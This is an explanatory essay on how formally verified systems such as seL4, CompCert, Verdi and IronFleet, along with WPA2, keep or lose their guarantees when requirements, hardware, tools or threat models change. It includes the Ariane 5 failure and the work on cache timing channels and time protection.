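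Klein listed better real-time support among the features the team wanted in 2015, and the kernel included real-time scheduling by 2017. The proofs have taken far longer. The project's list of releases marks features as unverified, functionally correct, functionally correct with integrity, or proved for information flow as well. An undated copy of seL4's known caveats lists the verification of mixed-criticality scheduling as in progress. The release notes for 13.0.0 and 14.0.0 list newly verified Arm configurations but no finished proof for this feature.

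Developers have also kept changing the feature. In release 13.0.0 they relaxed the rules for attaching scheduling contexts, so that one can belong to a thread and a notification at the same time. In 14.0.0 they fixed an error that let a thread be blocked while it was also in the queue of threads waiting for their budgets to refill, a contradiction that an invariant proof should catch. In 15.0.0 (2026) they changed the unit in which some time periods are set, and in 16.0.0 they added a missing queue check. On this evidence, the full proof was probably still unfinished in 2026, more than ten years after Klein's message.

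The delay has some advantages. If the team had completed the proof before relaxing the rules for scheduling contexts, it would have had to repair every proof that used the stricter rules. Waiting to verify a design until it stops changing avoids such repairs, but leaves users without the guarantee in the meantime.

### Proof designs that tolerate change

The seL4 verifiers use several techniques to stop a change from spreading, and each has a weakness.

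Types can make an invalid state impossible to write down. If address-space identifiers must have at most 7 bits, a 7-bit type guarantees this without a proof. A type can also show that a function only reads the state, or only touches threads, which makes it easy to prove that the function leaves everything else alone. But Klein and Kolanski point out that introducing a type is itself a change, that 7-bit numbers are awkward in Haskell, and that a type system may be too weak for the property in question. Types also help least with the rules that took most of the seL4 team's effort in 2009, which were specific to the kernel's algorithms, such as the link between reply capabilities and waiting threads. Simple type rules were usually easy to state, and Isabelle could check many of them automatically.

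Automation lets Isabelle find routine proof steps again after a change. For example, the seL4 team uses a command called `crunches` to prove in bulk that functions preserve a property. A tool-generated proof is more likely to work after a small change than one that spells out each step, but somebody has to build the tool and foresee which changes it should handle. In 2021 Klein and Kolanski judged that automating the whole proof was not yet possible for a kernel, and that automatic proof repair was still at an early stage.

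Abstraction hides details from proofs that do not need them. Most proofs about seL4's invariants leave certain choices in the abstract specification open, and the confidentiality work fills them in, so a change to one of those choices need not affect the general proofs. The fast path, for example, caused re-verification mainly between the design and the C code and little above that. Abstraction also helps inside a proof script, where a step that refers to a named collection of rules can keep working when somebody adds a rule to the collection. It fails when a change needs the hidden detail. Klein and Kolanski give mixed-criticality scheduling and multicore support as examples of such changes, and warn that breaking an abstraction can take a lot of work.

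Modular proofs divide the work so that a change to one part does not affect the others. seL4's original proofs mixed general facts with facts about one processor, and the team had to separate the two when it began to support other processors. The general proofs now state what they assume about a processor, and a separate proof for each processor justifies those assumptions. This gives reviewers an explicit list of assumptions to check. The separation is slow work. Brecknell described it in 2020, and the repository shows Kolanski still extending it to another file in July 2025. Isabelle also has to recheck the shared proofs for each processor. Klein and Kolanski add that a modular proof can conflict with the structure of fast code, and that a new version of the proof assistant can break several modules at once.

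Old structure can also add maintenance work. The seL4 team wrote its Haskell prototype so that programmers could run and test the design. Brecknell reported that nobody ran the prototype any more and that it mainly served to generate a specification, while the verifiers still spent time on details that existed only because of it. He hoped to remove it eventually.

In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), Woos, Wilcox and colleagues found the same pattern when they verified a very different system, a method by which a group of servers agrees on the order of commands. Their proof needed 90 invariants, and proving one often forced them to strengthen others. They hid details behind interfaces and wrote proof steps that find a fact by its form, so a step still works if the proof assistant renames the fact. The study supports the seL4 team's account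 of how invariants spread work, but it offers less evidence about requirements that change years later, because Woos and colleagues made most of their changes while building the first proof.

### A flaw in the specification itself

A proof that tolerates change well can also carry an error in the specification from one release to the next. An error fixed in release 13.0.0 appears to be an example. When a program asks the kernel for information, the kernel describes its reply in a register called `msgInfo`. The release notes list nine operations in which the kernel overwrote this register by mistake, including one that looks up the physical address of a page. The developers corrected all nine, but it is unclear from the notes whether the specification contained the same error.

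In March 2025, commenters in the Hacker News thread *The SeL4 Microkernel* discussed a fix for "register clobbering" that closely matches this one. They reported that the kernel had behaved as the specification required, and that the developers had to amend the proof because it had permitted the overwriting. The commenters were probably discussing the fix in the release note, but that is an inference, and a forum is weak evidence.

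The commenters disagreed about how serious the flaw was. One called it memory corruption and said it showed that the proof was less comprehensive than people believed. Another replied that the kernel had only corrupted a register belonging to the calling program, which could make that program malfunction but did not endanger the kernel. The second commenter describes the scope of the theorems better, because the integrity theorem limits whose data a program can change, and here the kernel was writing a reply to the program that had requested it. But the first commenter has a point about requirements, since a caller needs a reply it can read correctly. The code met a specification that did not capture this requirement, so the developers had to decide what the kernel should do and change the specification as well as the code.

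Proving a new property of an existing specification can expose other flaws. In release 14.0.0 the developers fixed an error in which the kernel could undo a change that a virtual-machine manager had made to a timer register. Alison Felizzi found it, and Ryan Barry found it independently during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. The team had already added a configuration for functional correctness on those processors in 13.0.0. If that proof covered the timer code, either the specification or the hardware model must have allowed the lost change. The integrity proof would probably not have led the verifiers to the overwritten replies, because a rule about who may write to a register does not specify the correct value.

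## When hardware, tools or surrounding software change

The seL4 team could decide when to add mixed-criticality scheduling, but it does not control when a chip maker revises a processor, a compiler gains an optimisation, or a customer installs a different network card. These changes do not alter the code, the specification or the proof, so the proof still passes and an AI system that repairs failed proofs has nothing to repair.

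If an environment assumption becomes false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer implies that the running system meets its specification.

### Ariane 5: the same code on a new rocket

A well-documented example comes from software that had no formal proof. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was nearly the same as on Ariane 4.

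One routine in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could resume the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this. The project kept the routine anyway, so that the two rockets would have common software.

The routine calculated a 64-bit floating-point number that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds the number was too large, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data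 and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables they found at risk. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin ruled out an overflow in the other three, and left those unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They were right about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the source code did not record their reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board concluded that a ground test using simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

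A formal proof that the conversion was safe would have had to assume that the number stays between −32,768 and 32,767, because nothing in the code limits it. That assumption was true on Ariane 4 and false on Ariane 5, but the same proof would have passed for both. The proof would have helped prevent the accident only if somebody had read the assumption and compared it with the new trajectory.

The error led to the loss of the rocket because of a second assumption, that faults would be random hardware faults. The Ariane programme designed its error handling for such faults, so the specification required the unit to shut down after any software exception. A backup can take over after a random fault, but it doesn't help when both units share a design error.

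### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Proofs have since replaced the assumption about the compiler, but only for some configurations.

After a compiler or linker upgrade, the maintainer can repeat seL4's automatic comparison of the binary with the C code if the configuration supports it and the build settings are suitable. The seL4 Foundation lists this comparison for only one of its nine verified configurations, on a 32-bit Arm board. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, also reports it for 64-bit RISC-V processors. In configurations without the comparison, a compiler upgrade can make an assumption of the proof false.

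The seL4 Foundation says the team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. But the Foundation lists the current boot code as an assumption, so the earlier proof evidently doesn't cover it.

The proof also assumes that managing the processor's caches does not affect how the kernel behaves, which is true only if the kernel manages them correctly. The seL4 16.0.0 release notes, from July 2026, describe a case on 32-bit Arm processors where it did not. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped, and because the kernel did not check for this, the operation could crash the kernel. If the formal model gives cache maintenance no effect, the proof would not have needed the missing check.

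Virtual memory is a partial exception. The proof relies on memory behaving in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the team has proved conditions that are supposed to guarantee this. However, the proof assistant can't check whether the list of conditions is complete, so people have to judge that.

The seL4 Foundation still reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code. But developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the same configurations, including code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

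### Moving seL4 to another processor

A new processor changes many of these assumptions at once. seL4's first proof covered only one configuration, for a 32-bit Arm processor with one core. New ports usually start as unverified code. The first RISC-V version, released in April 2018, ran only in a simulator and had no hardware support for floating-point arithmetic, according to The Register's *Brains behind seL4 secure microkernel begin RISC-V chip port* (2018). Verification for Intel processors was still under way then. The RISC-V version now has proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The Intel version has only a proof of functional correctness, which excludes the fast path for messages.

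According to Brecknell, threads and messages are in the shared part of the specification, and the structures for virtual memory are in a separate part for each type of processor. A processor uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical addresses, and these tables differ between processor families. In 2020 almost all the processor-specific proofs were about virtual memory, and no virtual-memory proof was shared between processors.

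Some changes cross this boundary. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit words, for example, affects kernel structures in the shared part. The specification has also been easier to share than the proofs. According to *arch split*, an early note on the seL4 proofs, the team had so far properly separated only the abstract specification and the proofs of its invariants.

Porting can also lead to a better specification. Page tables are irregular on Arm but perfectly regular on RISC-V, so the verifiers could describe a lookup with a single recursive function. They use this function in both the specification and the properties they prove. Klein and Kolanski report that the regular structure let them finish the proofs much faster. Brecknell hoped to reuse the approach for Intel and then Arm, which would require describing how each processor encodes a page-table entry.

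The number of combinations is a harder problem. Suppose the kernel supports four types of processor (32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, RISC-V and Intel) and four optional features: floating point, virtual machines, mixed-criticality scheduling and multicore. That gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 combinations, before counting boards. Some would be useless, but the seL4 Foundation's nine configurations still cover only a small part of what users could build. Brecknell calls this the "matrix problem".

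A proof for one processor usually has to be adapted for the next. In 2026 Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for mixed-criticality scheduling on RISC-V, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, and its next task was to port it to 64-bit Arm. Heiser had written in March that he expected this version of the kernel to be fully verified in 2027.

Combining features can also produce a system that the proof doesn't cover. seL4 has functional correctness proofs for Arm with virtual-machine support, but none for multicore. The seL4 13.0.0 release notes describe an error that let a program crash the kernel when both features were on, a configuration generally assumed to work. The 14.0.0 release notes list a fix for another crash, present since version 4.0.0, in the unverified virtual-machine support for Intel processors. Before changing a build option, a maintainer therefore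 has to check the exact combination against the list of verified configurations.

### Unverified software around verified code

Most verified programs also rely on an operating system, libraries, and a thin layer of unverified code that connects these to the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Verdi includes the implementation of Raft whose proof needed 90 invariants. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with duplicated network packets, incomplete disk writes and spurious operating-system errors.

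They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting layer | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in several pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepts any program if the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires each request to take effect only once |

None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors. A sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many users.

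All 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from a mismatch between what the verified code required and what the layer did. Chapar's algorithms, for instance, needed a reliable network, but its servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, so an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps lost data.

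One of these bugs involved code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified source. A recursive function ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover the function's use of stack memory.

IronFleet's specification had the same gap as the bank's withdraw operation, which did not distinguish a repeated request from a new one. IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, but the specification did not require it to, so the program still passed verification after the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They said they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. A team that builds on IronFleet has to read that comment, because a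 later version could drop the filter without breaking any proof.

The study covered only three research prototypes, so its proportions may not apply to other verified software. The researchers also could not estimate how many bugs they had missed. But IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three and no bugs in its connecting layer, which suggests that verifying more of this layer would help.

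Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests the connecting layer with the verified code removed, gives the verification tools programs that should fail, and disables parts of the verified code to see whether verification still passes.

Later work has reduced the gap most clearly at the instruction-set level. Heiser reports that the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now have formal specifications and that seL4's binary check uses them. Nobody has proved that the processors themselves meet these specifications. The gap between design and code is still a problem for distributed systems. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in production software based on Raft, a formally specified protocol, and attributes them to the assumptions of the people or language models that write the code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has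 an interest in this conclusion, and its examples are ordinary implementations, which have weaker guarantees than Verdi provides.

### A new prover or a new model

A new version of a proof assistant usually breaks only proof steps. If a library fact is renamed, for example, the maintainer updates every step that uses the old name, and the theorem stays the same. In a July 2025 copy of the seL4 proof repository, *seL4-L4.verified/proof*, the latest change to one directory was made in March 2022 to adapt it to the Isabelle2021-1 release. New versions of automatic provers can also break proofs. One proof in SPARK, a verifiable form of the Ada language, stopped passing under a newer prover.

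These failures take time to fix, but the maintainer can see them. Two other effects of an upgrade are more dangerous. The new version might change a library definition in the theorem statement, which would change what the theorem claims. Or it might stop reporting errors correctly, as IronFleet's build tool did. The maintainer can guard against the first by comparing the definitions before and after the upgrade, and against the second by checking that the tools reject a false claim.

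Revising the model of a processor or programming language always needs human judgment, because it changes the meaning of any theorem that relies on the model, even if the theorem's wording stays the same. CompCert has gone through many such revisions. Its main theorem states, roughly, that a compiled program behaves in a way the source program allows, and what this means depends on formal models of C and the target processor.

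CompCert's developers have extended both models. Their proof originally started from a simplified form of C in which expressions could not change variables. They later extended it to a fuller language in which expressions can do so and the order of evaluation is only partly specified. When they revised their memory model, they added a description of how numbers are stored as bytes. They began with PowerPC processors and later added Arm, Intel and RISC-V. As with seL4, much of the compiler and its proof is the same for all of them. Each new processor needs a model of its instructions and proofs that the compiler uses them correctly.

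Testing has found errors in CompCert too. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The seL4 Foundation quotes Yang and colleagues as saying that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time.

One of the problems they found was in the model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had a 16-bit field for a memory offset, but the model set no limit on the offset's size. For a program that needed a very large stack frame, CompCert produced an offset that did not fit. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected it, so the error did not produce a faulty program. To correct the model, the developers would have to add the limit and prove that the compiler respects it.

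### A register of assumptions

After the Ariane accident, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values its equipment supplied, and check each one against the restrictions on that equipment. It also wanted the documents that justify the code to get as much attention as the code. The maintainer of a verified system can follow this advice by keeping a register of assumptions, for example:

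| Assumption | When to check it again | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device can overwrite the kernel's memory | New board or network card | Hardware engineer | At start-up, compare the devices present with an approved list |
| The compiled code does what the C code says | New compiler or settings | Build engineer | Repeat the binary comparison, or test the binary if no comparison is available |
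| Each network message arrives exactly once | New network library or protocol | Maintainer of the connecting layer | Drop and duplicate messages in integration tests |
| A sensor value fits in 16 bits | New vehicle or flight path | Flight engineer | Simulate the flight, and check the range at run time |
| The build fails if a proof fails | New prover or build tool | Proof engineer | Submit a false claim |

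Some assumptions are easy to collect because they are explicit premises of the theorem. In the seL4 proofs, for example, the assumptions about the machine interface are written in formal logic. Others are implicit in the model. Verdi's proof assumed unlimited stack memory without listing it as a premise, so a search for premises would have missed it. To find such gaps, someone who knows the hardware or operating system has to read the model and look for behaviour it omits.

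Each recorded assumption needs an event that triggers its review, because the proof can still pass after the assumption becomes false. The person who orders a new network card may never have seen the theorem, so the purchasing procedure has to include sending the order to the owner of the assumption. The owner needs the authority to delay the change.

Integration tests try only some of the possible inputs, and a start-up check can identify a device but can't show that it behaves correctly. A run-time check needs a safe response to failure. On Ariane 5, the software detected the failed conversion, but the specified response was to shut down a unit that the rocket could not fly without. The inquiry board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data.

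When an assumption turns out to be false, the maintainer can change the system to make it true again, restrict how people may use the system, or revise the formal model and re-verify the code. Changing the system is often quickest. For the cache error on 32-bit Arm processors, the seL4 developers corrected the kernel so that a stale request could no longer crash it. If the hardware cannot be changed and users cannot avoid the problem, the maintainer has to revise the model, as Klein and colleagues proposed for spurious interrupts.

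The seL4 developers now look for false assumptions directly. They described release 16.0.0 as focusing on "validating assumptions". For release 17.0.0, later in 2026, they audited code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed in that release.

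## When the threat model changes

A verified system can become unsafe without any change to its code, specification or hardware. When somebody finds a new way to observe or interfere with the system, the threat model becomes out of date, but the proof still passes.

Sometimes a new threat only requires a stricter version of an existing rule. If thieves are emptying accounts, the bank can lower its daily withdrawal limit from 500 to 200 without changing the form of the specification. The resent withdrawal request needed a new kind of property, one about whole sequences of calls. Ruling out leaks of secret information requires yet another kind, because a single run cannot show that a program leaks.

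A confidentiality property compares two runs of a program, so no rule about a single run can replace it. For example, a program might hold a secret bit and print 0 in a run where the secret is 0. This run is harmless if the program always prints 0, but it leaks the secret if the program prints whatever the secret is. To tell which program we have, we need to know what it would have printed if the secret had been 1. Integrity is simpler in this respect, because comparing the states before and after an unauthorised write is enough to detect it.

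### seL4's information-flow property

seL4's confidentiality theorem makes this kind of comparison. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, divide the system into domains, each a group of programs with their memory and kernel objects, and work out from the access policy which domain may send information to which. For example, if domain 2 may read a page of memory that belongs to domain 1, information may flow from 1 to 2. It may not flow back unless the policy allows that too.

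Write s ~B t if domain B can observe no difference between the system states s and t. Suppose the policy gives domain A no way to send information to B, either directly or through other domains. Then the property is:

If s and t differ only in A's secrets, and s ~B t, then s′ ~B t′.

Here s′ and t′ are the states the system reaches from s and t after the same number of steps. Changing A's secrets must not change what B can observe, however long the system runs.

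The verifiers proved this through an equivalent condition on a single step. With D for the domain that is running, the condition is:

If s ~B t, the scheduler's state is the same in s and t, and s ~D t whenever D may send information to B, then s′ ~B t′ after one step.

B's observations after a step can therefore depend only on what B could observe before the step, on the scheduler, and on the running domain if the policy lets that domain send to B. The scheduler affects every domain by choosing which one runs. To stop it from passing on secrets, the verifiers made it follow a fixed timetable of domains, which no domain can influence.

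The theorem's threat model assumes that every program running after start-up is malicious, that these programs work together, and that the attacker knows all the code and the configuration. But the theorem also depends on how the designer configures the system. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that deletes its own capability might learn whether another domain still holds one. The developers had not explicitly considered this channel until the proof work exposed it. They left the kernel unchanged and required the designer to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a domain boundary. They also ruled out delivering device interrupts to domains, so drivers have to poll their devices.

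### What counts as observing

The definition of ~B determines which attacks the theorem covers. A can use anything the definition leaves out to send B a message without violating the property. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the kernel doesn't clear them when it switches domains, A can leave data there for B, and the proof might still hold because the formal model has no such registers.

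The formal model's most important omission was time. It had no clock, only a stream of timer interrupts, and the theorem treated the number that had passed as visible to every domain. In the detailed model, a long system call advanced the position in the stream by an amount that depended on the caller's data, so comparing states after every small step would have shown a leak. The verifiers therefore merged everything a domain does between two timer interrupts into one step. They argued, correctly, that no other domain can observe anything until it next runs.

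However, a program can make a system call just before its time slice ends. The kernel finishes some or all of that call before it switches domains, so the next domain can start late, and code running there can detect the delay. The developers knew about this delay and about leaks through shared caches, and they put timing channels outside the threat model. They argued that nobody could fully remove such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best option was to limit the leak to a rate acceptable for each deployment.

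### How caches leak

That exclusion became harder to accept in 2018, after researchers published the Spectre attacks. Processors guess what work a program will need and do it in advance. Spectre attacks exploit this work and recover secrets from its effect on timing. *No Security Without Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, 2018) argued that Spectre had shown timing channels to be a mainstream threat, and that operating systems should provide "time protection" as well as memory protection.

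The leak comes from hardware that makes programs faster. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a malicious program in domain A, the Trojan, wants to send one bit to a spy in domain B:

1. The spy reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. The kernel switches to the Trojan. To send a 1, the Trojan reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
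3. The kernel switches back to the spy, which reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Neither program touches the other's memory, and the spy reads the same values in both cases. Therefore s′ ~B t′ holds in the original model, although the spy has received the bit. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* lists other hardware that can leak this way, including the buffers that speed up address translation and those that help predict the next instruction. An honest program can also leak by accident if a secret key affects which memory it reads.

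### Partition, flush and pad

Under time protection, any hardware state that can affect timing must either belong to a single domain or be reset to a known condition before the next domain runs. The kernel needs three techniques to ensure this.

The kernel partitions the large caches outside the processor core. The physical address of a piece of data determines where these caches can store it, so the kernel can give A and B memory that maps to separate cache regions. This technique, called cache colouring, uses memory inefficiently because the regions have equal sizes and fixed positions.

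It clears the caches and buffers inside the core at every switch between domains, because they are too small to divide and they use virtual addresses, which overlap between programs.

The kernel pads the switch by delaying the start of the next domain until a fixed time. Flushing alone is not enough because a flush can take longer if the Trojan has left more modified data to write back to memory, so the Trojan can use the length of the flush to send a message. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, gives the sequence: record the time, switch domains, flush, wait until the slowest possible switch would have finished, reprogram the timer and return. For example, if a switch takes between 4 and 9 microseconds, the kernel always waits until 9 have passed. The Trojan must also be unable to move the deadline. If the count starts only when the kernel begins the switch, the Trojan can delay it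 with a late system call.

### Adding time to the specification

The original specification cannot express any of this. The verifiers have to add a clock and some description of the hardware state that affects timing. They don't need an exact model of a cache, which would require details that manufacturers are unlikely to provide. In outline, let f be the state inside the core, p_A and p_B the two domains' regions of the shared cache, and c the clock. While A runs, its secrets may affect f, p_A and c in any way. Then, at the switch to B:

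- The flush sets f to a fixed value, f₀.
- The padding sets c to a fixed time, d.
- p_B stays as B left it.

B therefore resumes with f₀, p_B and d, none of which depends on A's secrets. To match, the definition of s ~B t now also requires f, p_B and c to be the same in s and t whenever B is running.

Suppose the processor's flush instruction does not clear the branch predictor. If the verifiers model the instruction accurately, f can still depend on A's secrets after the switch, and the proof correctly fails. If they model a complete flush instead, the proof passes but relies on a false assumption about the environment.

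It is also hard to prove that p_B stays as B left it. The kernel reads and writes memory when it handles A's system calls, so the verifiers need to know which addresses it touches. The abstract specification leaves out how the kernel carries out a system call, so it doesn't include those addresses. The Trustworthy Systems project page *Time Protection* reports that two students completed theses in December 2025 on better ways to state and prove limits on the touched addresses, down to the specification of the C code.

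The need for a proof has also influenced how the kernel clears caches. If a processor has no suitable flush instruction, the kernel can try to push out old cache contents by loading its own data. Sison's group found this infeasible to verify without an accurate model of how every cache chooses what to discard. With a flush instruction, the verifiers only have to assume that the instruction works as described.

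### Missing hardware, and the proof in 2026

Qian Ge tested time protection on x86 and Arm processors during her doctoral research. Sison compares what she found with Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform on which his group works with ETH Zürich:

| What the kernel needs | x86 and Arm processors tested | Cheshire |
|---|---|---|
| A flush for all state inside the core | Missing for many components, some of which the kernel could not disable either | An instruction called `fence.t` |
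| A cheap flush of the innermost cache | On x86, only by flushing every level of cache | Part of `fence.t` |
| A wait until a fixed time | No hardware support, though waiting in software worked measurably well | Part of `fence.t` |
| A divisible shared cache | Equal regions in fixed positions | Regions of different sizes, with a separate flush for each |

Some timing channels were therefore impossible to close on the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested. Time protection can still reduce leakage on such hardware, but the planned theorem will not apply because it assumes that the processor provides the missing operations. Getting the full guarantee requires changing the hardware.

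The proof is not finished. Trustworthy Systems paused the work when a grant ran out, and announced new funding in January 2025. In July 2026, Sison said the team was still integrating the new requirements into seL4's correctness, security and refinement proofs. In a talk that September, *Where are we with time protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that a change of approach had removed the main cause of the many breakages in the existing correctness proofs. The group has also built, but not yet verified, ways for one domain to send messages to another or share memory with it without a timing channel in the reverse direction.

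Eight years after Ge and her colleagues called for time protection, seL4 has a working design and suitable experimental hardware but no complete proof. Funding explains part of the delay, so the eight years don't measure the effort involved.

### WPA2: a proof that left out a step

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for protecting Wi-Fi connections. Stopping the attack on it that researchers published in 2017 required a different formal model but no new hardware.

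When a device (the client) joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point already share a secret, which may come from the Wi-Fi password. They exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to derive a fresh session key and confirm that they both have it. After message 3, the client installs the key (prepares to encrypt data with it) and sends message 4 as confirmation. The client then encrypts each packet with the session key and a packet number, called a nonce, which starts at 0 and goes up with every packet.

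In 2005, researchers published proof sketches that the handshake keeps the session key secret and lets each side be sure of the other's identity. The encryption protocol also had a security proof. But in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to attack the combination. An attacker positioned between the client and the access point blocks message 4, so the access point gets no confirmation and sends message 3 again. The client then reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to 0, so its next packets reuse nonces.

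Reusing a nonce is dangerous because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, K, which the client combines with the packet by exclusive or (⊕). If the client encrypts packets P₁ and P₂ with the same K, the attacker can combine the encrypted versions, C₁ and C₂:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

An attacker who knows or guesses P₁ can work out P₂ without learning the key. The attacker also can't forge handshake messages, so the properties from 2005 still hold.

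The encryption protocol is secure only if the client never uses the same nonce twice with the same key, and the handshake was supposed to ensure this. The model of the handshake had no step for installing a key, so nobody could use it to check whether a client might install the same key twice.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It left out every counter except the one for the group key, which protects broadcast messages, and assumed that this counter only increases. It treated each handshake as a straight sequence of messages, without the repeats that the Wi-Fi standard allows. Each simplification was enough on its own to hide the attack.

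The first official repair was incomplete. The standards body, IEEE, adopted a countermeasure slightly different from the one Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, and their 2018 paper, *Release the Kraken*, showed how to get around it. They had the client install a new group key, then used messages from Wi-Fi's power-saving mode to make it reinstall an older one. They concluded that formal modelling would help to secure the standard.

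Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin, an automatic prover for security protocols. It includes repeated messages, key installation, counters and the power-saving mode. They also gave the attacker a new ability to learn a key from any two different messages encrypted with that key and the same nonce. Reusing a nonce usually does less damage in practice, so a proof against this attacker is stronger than it needs to be. If they had left the attacker unchanged and proved only that one particular key never repeats a nonce, they would have missed attacks that exploit a repeated nonce under some other key.

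Much of the property could stay the same. It still requires the session key to remain secret, but this requirement is now stronger because the attacker has another way to learn the key.

If Cremers and colleagues remove the repairs from the model, the 2017 attack reappears. Tamarin can prove that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides when the model includes two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens suggested. Under these countermeasures, a client must not reset the nonce of a key it has already installed, and it must delete the group key before entering power-saving mode. The analysis needed around 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved all but three without manual guidance, in about two hours on an eight-core machine.

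These proofs cover the protocol's design but not the devices that implement it. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept encrypting and sending data after a client disconnected, a flaw known as Kr00k. Cremers and colleagues also left open whether an attacker can still make a repaired client reinstall a group key and accept old broadcast messages again.

### From an advisory to a revised property

A security advisory usually describes one attack on one product. To use it, the maintainer of a verified system can follow five steps:

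1. Translate the advisory into an attacker ability.
2. Ask whether the formal model can represent that ability.
3. If it cannot, extend the model.
4. Show that the old design fails in the extended model.
5. Repair the design and prove the new property.

Suppose an advisory warns that attackers can find out which accounts exist at the bank by timing how long `withdraw` takes to refuse a request. A refusal takes 2 milliseconds if the account exists and 9 if it does not.

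The maintainer should describe the attacker's ability broadly: an attacker can send any account number and observe both the reply and how long it takes. If the description covers only the exact attack in the advisory, the repair may stop only that attack.

The maintainer checks whether the model can represent the attacker's ability by trying to write the attack as a run of the model. This fails for `withdraw` because its specification includes balances and replies but not durations, so the maintainer adds a duration to each call. The new property is that, for any account the attacker has no right to know about, the reply and the duration are the same whether or not the account exists.

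The old design fails this property because 2 is not equal to 9. This check tests the extended model. If the old design passed, the model would still be missing the attack, and a proof about the repaired design would not mean much. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a failed proof does not show that the old design fails, since it may only mean that nobody has found the right argument yet. The maintainer needs two concrete runs that the attacker can tell apart. Looking for them may also reveal leaks that the advisory missed. For example, the bank might reply "insufficient funds" in one case and "no such account" in the other, which would reveal the answer without any timing.

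The bank could repair the design by sending every refusal after exactly 10 milliseconds, with the same wording. The maintainer then proves the new property and checks that the old ones still hold, which can take most of the effort. Murray and colleagues spent only about 2 of their roughly 51 person-months on adding seL4's new scheduler, and the rest on revising the specification and on proofs.

The bank should fix the leak without waiting for the proof. In the WPA2 case, the proof that the countermeasures worked came three years after the attack. But the official WPA2 repair was bypassed, which is a good reason to finish the proof afterwards.

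People extended the models for both seL4 and WPA2, so these cases are not direct evidence of how well AI would do it. AI could plausibly draft a definition of the attacker's new ability, extend the model, search for runs that expose a leak, and repair the proofs. The fourth step is a useful check on a draft because it tests whether the model reproduces the known attack. But AI could fit the model too closely to that one attack, so a person who understands the system should read the definition of what the attacker can do and observe, and try variants of the attack.

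AI can estimate how much a repair would slow the system, but the people responsible for the system have to decide whether the protection is worth it. For seL4's timing channels, the options included refusing system calls near the end of a time slice and flushing or dividing the caches. All reduce performance, and Murray and colleagues held that the right choice depends on the deployment. The bank likewise has to decide whether hiding account numbers justifies slower refusals. If it prints those numbers on every cheque, it may reasonably accept the leak. The maintainer should then record in the threat model that the leak is excluded, as seL4's verifiers did for timing channels, so that nobody later assumes the proof covers it.

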